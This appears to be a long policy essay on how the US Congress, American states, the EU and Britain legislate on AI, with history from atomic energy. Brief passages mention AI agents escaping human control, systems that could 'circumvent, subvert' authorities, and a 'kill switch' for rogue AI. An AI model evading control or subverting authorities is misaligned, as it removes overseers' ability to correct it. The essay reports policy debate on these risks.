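President Trump has acted on AI mainly by executive order. His order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, mostly concerned the states. He wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard and accepted that he needed Congress to create one. In the meantime, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them. He also asked two advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, though not those on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

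An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade judges that particular laws are invalid. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) points out that Congress voted to override state rules on airline prices, whereas the administration is seeking uniform AI rules through lawsuits.

In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later and argued that the law compelled discrimination, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado has since replaced the law with a narrower one. The lawsuit may have contributed, but the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) notes that the governor had expressed reservations when he signed the original in 2024.

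In his order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The public will therefore find it hard to judge whether the threshold is sensible. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

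That same month, however, his administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and that a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. For part of the month, Anthropic was in much the same position as a company that had lost a licence, although Congress had never created a licensing scheme.

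On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, though they will meet regularly to set standards. Of the three models Summers and McDaniel described, the accord most resembles the film studios' industry association. Reporters can now compare the companies' conduct with a public promise, but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty under the accord.

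On the same day, Trump told officials to propose a federal definition of superintelligence within 60 days. Members of Congress have not agreed on a definition and may adopt this one when they write a law.

Presidents can revoke executive orders at any time, so policy made by order can change completely after an election. Congress finds it much harder to undo them. Senator Ed Markey and other Democrats introduced a bill to block the December order, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, but Trump could veto it. In the earlier example of Krehbiel's model, existing law had a strictness of 5 and senator 67 wanted 3. If the president could move policy to 4 by order, that senator would prefer it to 5 and help sustain his veto of any bill to move it back. A gridlocked Congress therefore gives the president more power than one that can legislate.

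### State legislatures

MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. By 20 March 2026, legislators in 44 states and Washington, D.C. had introduced over 800 more, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 were under consideration that year.

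Many of these bills will never pass, so the number of laws is a better measure of what states are doing. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. It also counts 28 new laws on data centres. The Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) gives a lower total for the same six months, presumably because the campaign group defines an AI law more narrowly.

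Party makes little difference to whether a state acts. Among states where one party held the governorship and both chambers, 61% of Republican states and 69% of Democratic ones had passed AI laws by July. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have influenced which subjects states chose, since they turned towards child safety and data centres, which Trump had exempted from preemption. Those subjects are also popular with voters, so the states might have chosen them anyway.

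Most state laws concern chatbots, schools, health insurance and other everyday uses of AI. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, and California's took effect on 1 January 2026. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) describes how California's law came about. The legislature first passed SB 1047, which would have made developers submit safety plans, undergo independent audits and accept liability for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for alternatives. Their recommendations shaped a milder bill, SB 53, which requires more transparency and protects whistleblowers. Major technology companies opposed SB 53, but Anthropic and some critics of SB 1047 endorsed it.

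This is a better record of debate than Congress has on frontier AI, because legislators replaced a bill with one that answered some of the objections to it. Illinois later became the first state to require independent audits of frontier models. Since amendments in March 2026, New York's law has applied to developers with revenue of at least $500 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). If all three laws stay in force, Congress can see whether Illinois's audits find problems that transparency alone misses.

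### Laws made for people in other states

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, objects that state laws govern people who had no say in them. A developer is unlikely to train one model for California and another for everyone else, so a Californian rule about training affects users in Ohio, who cannot vote for California's legislators. Frazier writes in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (2025) that every day of congressional inaction is "tantamount to delegating AI governance to Sacramento".

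He is right that Ohioans cannot hold California's legislature to account, but they cannot vote for OpenAI's executives either. If California repealed its law and Congress did nothing, the company's own policy would apply instead, and Ohioans would have even less say. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer a federal law to a state law, but a poor reason to prefer no law. Its strength also depends on the rule. Requiring a company to publish its safety plan gives Ohioans information and burdens them very little, whereas a Californian ban on training a model could deprive them of something they wanted.

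Frazier also wants Congress to stop states from acting on the smallest possibility of an existential disaster, and to encourage experimentation by AI companies. He thinks the fixed thresholds in California's and New York's laws will become outdated. His proposals may be good policy, but they do not follow from his point about consent, because representatives of the whole country could also vote for stricter rules than California's.

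Supporters of state laws can also reply that Congress may preempt them at any time. Congress has already addressed the subject, since the Senate voted to reject the moratorium on state laws. Most of the lawmaking debate on AI has also taken place in the states. A federal law that preempted state laws without adopting binding rules of its own would move authority to Congress without deciding much about how AI should be governed.

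### Ballot measures

In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local contests over data centres, and opponents of development won 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites a count of 47 measures, with 44 results for restriction, one against and two undecided. Such counts can differ because, for example, the four zoning changes that voters rejected in Wilmington, Ohio, might count as one contest or four.

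The measures mostly address local effects. Many cap a facility's electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts, and some impose only a temporary halt. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Isabel Nissley, who covered the Ohio votes for WVXU, said in *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) that residents worried about electricity bills, noise, water, pollution and officials' secrecy about projects. Angela Huffman, who helped lead the opposition in Upper Sandusky, told reporters that she did not oppose AI in general.

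These laws were poorly suited to stopping AI, if that was what voters wanted. Data centres also run streaming services and social media, and a company that cannot build in one town can train the same model elsewhere. WVXU reports that Ohio projects with permits will largely go ahead. Some voters may have had the wider worries about AI that McDaniel suspected, but the results cannot show how many.

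The votes are better evidence that people want to take part in such decisions. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Some measures require officials to get public approval before allowing a project. In Piqua, Ohio, voters removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta. However, the demand for participation was not universal. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the one measure that failed, in Harwood, North Dakota, would have required public hearings on large industrial projects.

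Voters do not have to give reasons, though campaigners on both sides usually do. People outside the town have no vote, even if they would use the data centre or breathe the fumes from its generators. A town may also find its decision hard to change. Only another public vote can reverse the Kansas ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). That protects the ban from lobbying, but it could be awkward if, by 2030, a cleaner design needed little water.

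### Delegation to an agency

Congress could keep more control by passing laws that leave room for later changes. The most familiar method is to set an aim and let an agency write the detailed rules. For example, Congress might require developers to prevent their models from helping anyone make a pathogen, and let the agency revise the tests for compliance as models improve.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a trap in leaving decisions to agencies. Governing a complicated technology takes experts, but Congress, the courts and the public then struggle to understand what the experts have done. The usual remedy is to make agencies document their decisions and respond to comments, which slows them down. A recent revision of the national air quality standard for fine particles changed one number, yet it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page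 explanation. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in three years, so a rule written at that speed could be obsolete by the time it took effect.

The Supreme Court has also limited what Congress can delegate and how. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for major policy choices. Since a 2024 decision, regulators have had to seek certain civil penalties in court instead of imposing the penalties directly. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Voters would therefore know to blame the president for an AI agency's decisions, but members of Congress who distrusted the president would have less reason to create such an agency.

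With delegation, Congress therefore has fewer laws to write but still needs expertise. Members would have to draft a mandate clear enough to survive in court, fund the agency, and question its officials closely enough to notice if a test had stopped working. They would need committee staff and advisers like GAO's science team to do this. Caputo suggests that AI could help by searching an agency's records for the assumptions behind its conclusions. That might save a committee a great deal of reading, but the committee could be using an AI company's product to check the agency that regulates that company.

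### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law, or part of one, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The June 2026 draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill put a three-year sunset on preemption. Congress would then have had to reconsider the federal ceiling, with three years of experience to draw on.

A sunset clause lets a law's opponents benefit from gridlock, because they only have to block renewal instead of assembling a majority for repeal. When preemption expires, states can enforce their own rules again, but when a duty to test models expires, companies may have no duty at all. Legislators who want lasting safeguards should therefore be wary of putting a sunset clause on the whole law. They could instead let a technical threshold expire and have a stricter default replace it unless Congress or the agency adopts a new threshold.

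Congress also has trouble meeting its own deadlines. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, lapsed on 12 June 2026 after members repeatedly failed to agree on renewing it. Lau and colleagues say agencies were expected to continue under existing certifications until March 2027, so the lapse had little immediate effect. An AI testing law might have no similar arrangement to keep testing going after it lapsed. A sunset clause works as intended only if members study the evidence before the deadline and leadership finds time for a vote.

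### Emergency powers

If a dangerous system were spreading across the internet, neither a new law nor a three-year rulemaking would be quick enough. Congress could authorise an official to act at once and review the decision afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a company's AI development over an imminent catastrophic risk could work this way.

The review is a weak check if the president can block its result. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, presidents can declare an emergency and use special powers that other laws provide. Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

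Congress could reverse the default for AI by making emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless both chambers approve them. Officials could then act quickly but would need Congress's consent to keep the power longer. But a deadlocked Congress might let a justified order expire, allowing a dangerous system to restart. Guaranteeing a prompt vote by simple majority would reduce that risk, because neither the Speaker nor a filibuster could block the vote.

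Members would also need to see the evidence, some of it secret, and be in Washington to vote. If an official had issued a 30-day order the day after the House left for its campaign break in September 2026, the order would have expired before members were due back.

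## Parliaments with other party systems

Congress is polarised, has many veto points and is short of expertise, so it is hard to tell which of these problems most obstructs AI legislation. Other legislatures have different combinations of these problems. No group in the European Parliament has a majority, so rival groups must cooperate to pass anything. In Britain one party usually controls the House of Commons and can pass almost any bill its leaders want. If polarisation is the main obstacle in Washington, parliaments that are less polarised should debate AI more, debate it better or at least pass more laws on it.

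### The Discourse Quality Index

Political scientists use the Discourse Quality Index to compare how well parliaments debate. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) bases the index on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences after a free exchange of reasons. Coders read a transcript speech by speech and score, in seven categories, only the speeches that make a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done. Habermas also wanted speakers to be sincere, but the index leaves out sincerity because nobody can observe it.

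Suppose an opposition member makes this invented speech during a debate on an AI bill:

> Parliament should require outside tests of the most powerful AI models. A company that tests its own product has a reason to overlook faults, so independent testers will find dangers that it misses. That would make the country safer. The minister argues that tests would delay new medicines. Her point is important, and I would support an exemption for models that only hospitals use.

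A coder might score it as follows:

| Category | Range | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0–1 | 1 | Nobody prevents him from speaking |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | 2 | He gives one complete reason for the tests; two would earn a 3 |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | 2 | He appeals to the good of the whole country |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | 1 | He says nothing good or bad about the people the tests would help |
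| Respect for others' demands | 0–2 | 1 | He neither praises nor attacks the minister's wish to avoid compulsory tests |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | 3 | He calls the point about medicines important |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | 2 | He offers a compromise on the bill under debate |

If he had instead said that the minister was repeating what her friends in the industry had told her, his score for counterarguments would have fallen to 1, and his scores for respecting her demand and for constructive politics to 0. His level of justification would have stayed at 2. The index has no category for accuracy, so a complete but false reason scores as high as a true one.

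In a test of the index, two coders separately scored 56 speeches from a five-hour House of Commons debate about women's issues in 1998. They agreed on 461 of 504 judgements (91.5%), but agreed less often (73%) about the level of justification, which takes the most interpretation. Both had helped to design the index, so other coders might agree less often. Every speech scored 0 for constructive politics, because nobody moved from their opening position.

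### Where debate is better

*Antecedents of deliberation* (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2009), a chapter of a book first published in 2004, applied the index to debates in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures* (Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2005), the same team's summary, reports that debate was better in consensus systems, where several parties share power, than in competitive ones. Debate was also better in second chambers, in closed sessions, and on issues where the parties had not started far apart. The main improvement was in how respectfully members treated each other.

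These results support the idea that polarisation harms debate, but they do not suggest that American institutions are especially bad for it. Presidential systems did better than parliamentary ones, perhaps because a president stays in office when a bill fails, so members can defy their party without bringing down the government. The United States also has a powerful second chamber. However, in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, Bächtiger and Lindell point out that the debates date from the late 1980s and 1990s and that the researchers did not choose them at random. Parties in Congress have become more disciplined since then, so the advantage of a presidential system may have shrunk.

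*Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians* (Bächtiger and Beste, 2017) reports that politicians justify their positions more fully in public sessions but show more respect in closed ones. The best debates came close to Habermas's ideal, but they took place when a second chamber in a consensus system met privately, with weak party discipline, on an issue that did not divide the parties much. Those conditions rarely coincide. They also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame for a decision, an objection Bächtiger and Beste take from the political scientist Gerry Mackie. They therefore recommend a lower standard for public sessions, under which politicians give sound reasons for competing policies but need not be open to changing their minds.

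Better debate also did little to change what parliaments decided. Steiner and his colleagues found that high-quality debates tended to precede unanimous or nearly unanimous votes, possibly because members who already agreed had little reason to be rude. The quality of debate had almost no effect on how egalitarian the decisions were. This result may not carry over to AI laws, which can be wise or reckless regardless of how egalitarian they are, but it is a reason not to expect too much from courteous discussion.

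### Speech about AI and work in 33 parliaments

The largest study of what parliaments have said about AI concerns its effects on work. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches that members and ministers gave in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used only debates of the full lower house, or of the single chamber in unicameral parliaments.

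A multilingual search for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 speeches. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then read these and picked out 5,317 that connected AI with work. It recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and which responses the speaker proposed. The researchers did not tell the model the speaker's party, though a speech may reveal it.

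The lead human coder read 538 speeches to check the model and agreed with it 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. The model's F1 score, which is lowered by both wrong and missed labels and equals 1 when there are neither, was 0.89 for diagnoses of threats and opportunities and 0.88 for responses. On 190 deliberately difficult speeches, a second coder agreed with the model about relevance 85.8% of the time. The coding seems reliable, but the model coded only speeches that the word search had found.

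Speeches that matched the word search rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all speeches that were about AI and work, which tripled from about 0.19% to 0.57%, still only about one speech in 175.

More than half of the responses that speakers proposed (55.2%) were to enable and invest in AI, for example through subsidies and infrastructure. Regulation and restriction, which ranged from workers' rights over automated decisions to a ban, made up 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Compensation, such as unemployment insurance, a basic income or shorter working hours, made up only 2.3%. Chueri and Törnberg had expected compensation to be the least prominent response because few people have yet lost their jobs to AI, although earlier research on automation had treated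 it as the main political question.

Parties of every kind gave AI and work a similar amount of attention but described it differently:

| Party family | Diagnosis | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | Threat more often than opportunity | Regulation and enablement about equally |
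| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement and investment |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and radical right | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Enablement and investment |

The percentages cover speeches with a clear diagnosis and can add up to more than 100, because one speech may describe both a threat and an opportunity. The radical right's enthusiasm is surprising, since earlier studies found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to vote for such parties. Members of governing parties were also more favourable to AI than members of opposition parties, even after adjusting for party family, country and year.

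Some of the regulation that speakers wanted had little to do with controlling AI at work. Copyright and protection for the media and creative industries was the largest topic, at 36.1% of the mentions. Software that manages workers, rules for platform work and human oversight together made up only 13.0%.

### Attention without American polarisation

Many of the 33 parliaments, including those of Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, have coalition governments and several competitive parties. If American-style party conflict kept AI off the agenda, these parliaments should have spent more time on it and raised the average. Taiwan's and Singapore's parliaments talked most about AI and work, although two hostile camps compete for power in Taiwan and one party has governed Singapore since before its independence. The importance of technology to both economies seems to explain this better than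 their party systems do. Speakers in the United States and Germany, whose party systems also differ greatly, both leaned strongly towards describing AI as an opportunity.

This evidence against polarisation is only suggestive. The researchers did not measure polarisation, and they warn against relying on national rankings because parliaments keep their records differently. There is also no agreed standard for how much a parliament should talk about AI, and a share of 0.57% might be reasonable when members also have to discuss hospitals, wars and the budget.

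The study also leaves out much of the debate about transformative AI. A speech about agents escaping human control would count only if the speaker connected it with work, and the data end three months before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The study excludes committees and second chambers, where members often discuss technology in more detail. Because it counts frames, a member who merely asserts that robots will take everyone's job adds as much to the total for threats as one who spends ten minutes explaining which jobs are at risk.

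The responses nevertheless suggest another reason parliaments might neglect the hardest decisions. When most parties want to speed up the adoption of AI, none of them has much reason to ask whether to slow it down. The losing side, which in Schattschneider's account has an interest in drawing in the crowd, then consists mostly of small left-wing parties.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in turning debate into law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each adopt a position and then have to agree on a single text.

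The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems by their use. It prohibited a few uses, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and set light rules for most others. General-purpose models had no obvious place in this scheme, because the same model might be used to write poems and to rank job applicants. The Council began drafting provisions on general-purpose AI in 2021 and included them in the position it adopted in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

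A social democrat, Brando Benifei, and a liberal, Dragoș Tudorache, jointly led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. Members proposed more than 3,000 amendments. In June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position included duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models behind products like ChatGPT.

Small teams from the three institutions then negotiated in private meetings known as trilogues. In November France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators reached a compromise in December after a final three-day round of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, and those whose models took more than 10^25 computing operations to train would also have to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. (The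 FRONTIER Act's threshold in the United States is ten times as high.) Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

The AI Act is the best example of a less polarised legislature passing a broad AI law, which Congress has not done. Rival groups wrote it together, and about 85% of the members who took part in the final vote supported it. But the duties for the largest models, which matter most for transformative AI, entered the bill late, and negotiators settled the main dispute about them in private. Citizens could compare Parliament's position with the final text, but they could not hear why its negotiators gave way on some points and not others. Bächtiger and Beste's findings suggest that the talks may have been more respectful than a public debate but less well argued. Lord and Tamvaki found that institutional arrangements affected the quality of debate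 in the European Parliament too, though the debates they coded took place years before the AI Act.

The process was also slow, taking almost three years from the proposal to the final vote. The Council had already drafted rules on general-purpose AI when ChatGPT appeared, but the bill was still unfinished, so negotiators could add stricter duties for the largest models.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law then postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for others. The first of these duties had been due to apply in August 2026. The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that were not yet ready. That is a reasonable argument, but the delay means that job applicants will wait more than six and a half years after the original proposal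 for the protection it offered them. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

### Britain's missing bill

British parties attack each other as readily as American ones, but the opposition cannot stop a government with a large majority from passing laws. The House of Lords can amend a bill and delay it, usually for about a year. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to establish those rules.

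In 2023 the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed 12 challenges for anyone governing AI, and its later report, *Governance of AI*, suggested how policymakers could meet them. Lord Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a bill to create an AI Authority, which included a clause on "meaningful citizen engagement", according to his *AI Regulation Report* (2025). But in October 2025, evidence published by UK Parliament described the consultation on the government's own bill as delayed and the bill's likely scope as too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT.

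Members of the Lords have repeatedly raised AI, particularly its effect on copyright. Copyright dominated the last stage of a data bill, when the two houses sent amendments back and forth, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A Lords committee published a report on AI and copyright in March 2026. The issue has identifiable victims and an organised industry behind it, which may explain why members spend so much time on it, both in the Lords and in the 33 lower houses that Chueri and Törnberg studied.

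In 2026 some members turned to catastrophic risk. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency and let operators challenge the decision in the High Court. His supporters included a former Conservative science minister, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar amendment in the Lords. The government rejected the idea.

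In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. A system could meet this definition without exceeding human ability in most fields. More than 70 members of the two houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government help.

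Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses and several parties. On 14 September, after an inquiry of more than a year, the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explains that British law mostly applies once somebody uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test or block a system before its release, and developers cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. The committee also wanted certain prohibitions, including on the development of very powerful AI, with a public consultation on the details.

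Witnesses to the inquiry disagreed. The data protection regulator told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. After the report came out, the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) objected in *AI & Human Rights* that one regulator for every industry might lack specialist knowledge. The inquiry was closer to public debate than most of what Congress has done on the subject, because witnesses gave evidence in public and the committee published its reasons.

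The government then had until 14 November to answer, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments. On 30 November Burnham answered questions in person from the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. An American president faces no such regular questioning by Congress. Burnham warned of a "tipping point" and cited the AI Security Institute's view, which the institute called highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human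 control, calls for global action* reports that he accepted the world could not wait that long.

### Obstacles besides polarisation

Labour had the votes to pass a frontier AI law, and ministers had better access to expertise than their American counterparts. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the AI Security Institute's annual budget at about eight times that of its American equivalent. Polarisation cannot explain why Britain has no law, since support for the kill switch also crossed party lines. Ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable and chose not to use it for such a law. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the government is struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers also want economic growth from AI, which fits the finding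 that governing parties speak of it more favourably than opposition parties.

The EU's success is weaker evidence that reducing polarisation would produce a law in Washington, because strict European rules on frontier AI fall mainly on foreign companies. France and Germany became more cautious about such rules when they had promising developers of their own to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Even a united Congress would be regulating some of its own country's most valuable companies.

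Polarisation can be a serious obstacle in the United States even if it is not the main one everywhere. If Burnham wanted a frontier AI law, his party could pass it through the Commons without opposition votes, whereas the Democratic leaders of the next Congress will need Republican votes in the Senate and will have to avoid or override the president's veto.

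## How legislatures debated earlier technologies

Politicians have often had to decide about technologies that few of them understood. Atomic energy, recombinant DNA, research on human embryos, genetically modified crops and the early internet led to public arguments in the United States or Britain. The cases differ in who raised the issue, how much the public could find out, what the legislature did, how long it took and what followed.

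### Atomic energy, 1945–46

The United States built the atomic bomb without a public debate. The wartime Manhattan Project hid its budget requests among those of other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the chairmen of four committees handled the requests and kept the secret from the other members. Most people learned of the bomb when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The government published a technical history of the project a few days later, so citizens could read about the physics before Congress began to discuss a law on atomic energy.

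On 3 October President Truman asked Congress to legislate on atomic energy. Andrew May in the House and Edwin Johnson in the Senate introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It would have given control of atomic energy and atomic research to a powerful commission whose members the president would have had little power to dismiss. People who broke its secrecy rules would have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

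May's committee at first held only one day of hearings. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb objected to the hurry and to military control of their research in peacetime. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they became political activists and found allies in civic groups. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that their protests had flooded the committee and that some talked of breaking army security rules to force a confrontation. But Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, three of the most senior scientists, considered the bill acceptable.

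Truman privately withdrew his support that autumn. The scientists' campaign had slowed the bill, but the Congressional Research Service also reports that White House officials had noticed how much power the bill would take from the president. The campaign's main effect was probably to give officials time to reread the bill.

The Senate meanwhile created a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut. It began wide-ranging hearings on 27 November, and on 20 December McMahon introduced a bill for a civilian commission whose members the president could dismiss. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told senators that the bill was weak on security and that the military should keep custody of the weapons.

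Groves lost the argument about civilian control, but the bill moved from the free exchange of information towards secrecy, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. After five months of committee argument, Time's *The Congress* reported that the senators all wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, although scientists insisted there was no secret to guard. In July the House voted 99 to 94 to remove a provision for sharing information on industrial uses with other countries, according to the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946).

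The Senate passed the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act on 1 June 1946. The House passed it on 20 July, by 256 votes to 79 according to the Congressional Research Service. According to *United States Action*, on Papers Past, one Republican told the House that the bill set the stage for "the first Munich of World War III". Truman signed it on 1 August, less than a year after Hiroshima. Congress acknowledged in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that the effects of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined" and that it would have to revise the law.

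The debate over atomic energy was good by most standards. Opponents of the first bill gave their reasons in public, a committee spent months examining the alternatives, and Congress passed a very different law. But floor debate in both chambers concentrated on patents and private enterprise, and members barely discussed one of the law's most important provisions, which created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

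### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The joint committee had nine members from each chamber, and no party could hold more than five of each chamber's nine seats. Bills that mainly concerned atomic energy had to go to it. The new Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department in 1954. If the House and Senate passed different versions of one of the committee's bills, its own members negotiated the final text. The committee employed about 20 staff, while a 1946 law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.

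These powers spared the committee several problems Congress now has with AI. The committee had its own experts, access to secret information and no rival committees to fight over each bill. Serving on it did not count against the Senate's limits on other assignments, so members stayed for years and came to know the subject well.

The committee used its access to secrets to keep power from the rest of Congress. Stuart Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years, but he did not know how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were until he joined the joint committee in 1971. According to a 1974 file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, many members of Congress felt poorly informed about atomic matters, even though the committee published numerous unclassified reports.

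The joint committee's members also shared the goal of developing nuclear power in the country, and for years they pressed a cautious commission to move faster. Their shared goal made them effective, but few of them had much reason to look for dangers. When the public became worried about reactor safety in the early 1970s, critics objected that the commission was both promoting and regulating the technology. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

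A joint committee on AI, like the one Chris Van Hollen supports, could avoid some of these faults by sharing what it learned with other members and limiting how long anyone served. It would be harder to prevent members from becoming attached to the industry they oversaw. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy started out as believers in nuclear technology rather than captives of the industry, and many of the members of Congress who know most about AI believe in AI too.

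### Recombinant DNA, 1974–77

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria. Some of them feared that a bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk.

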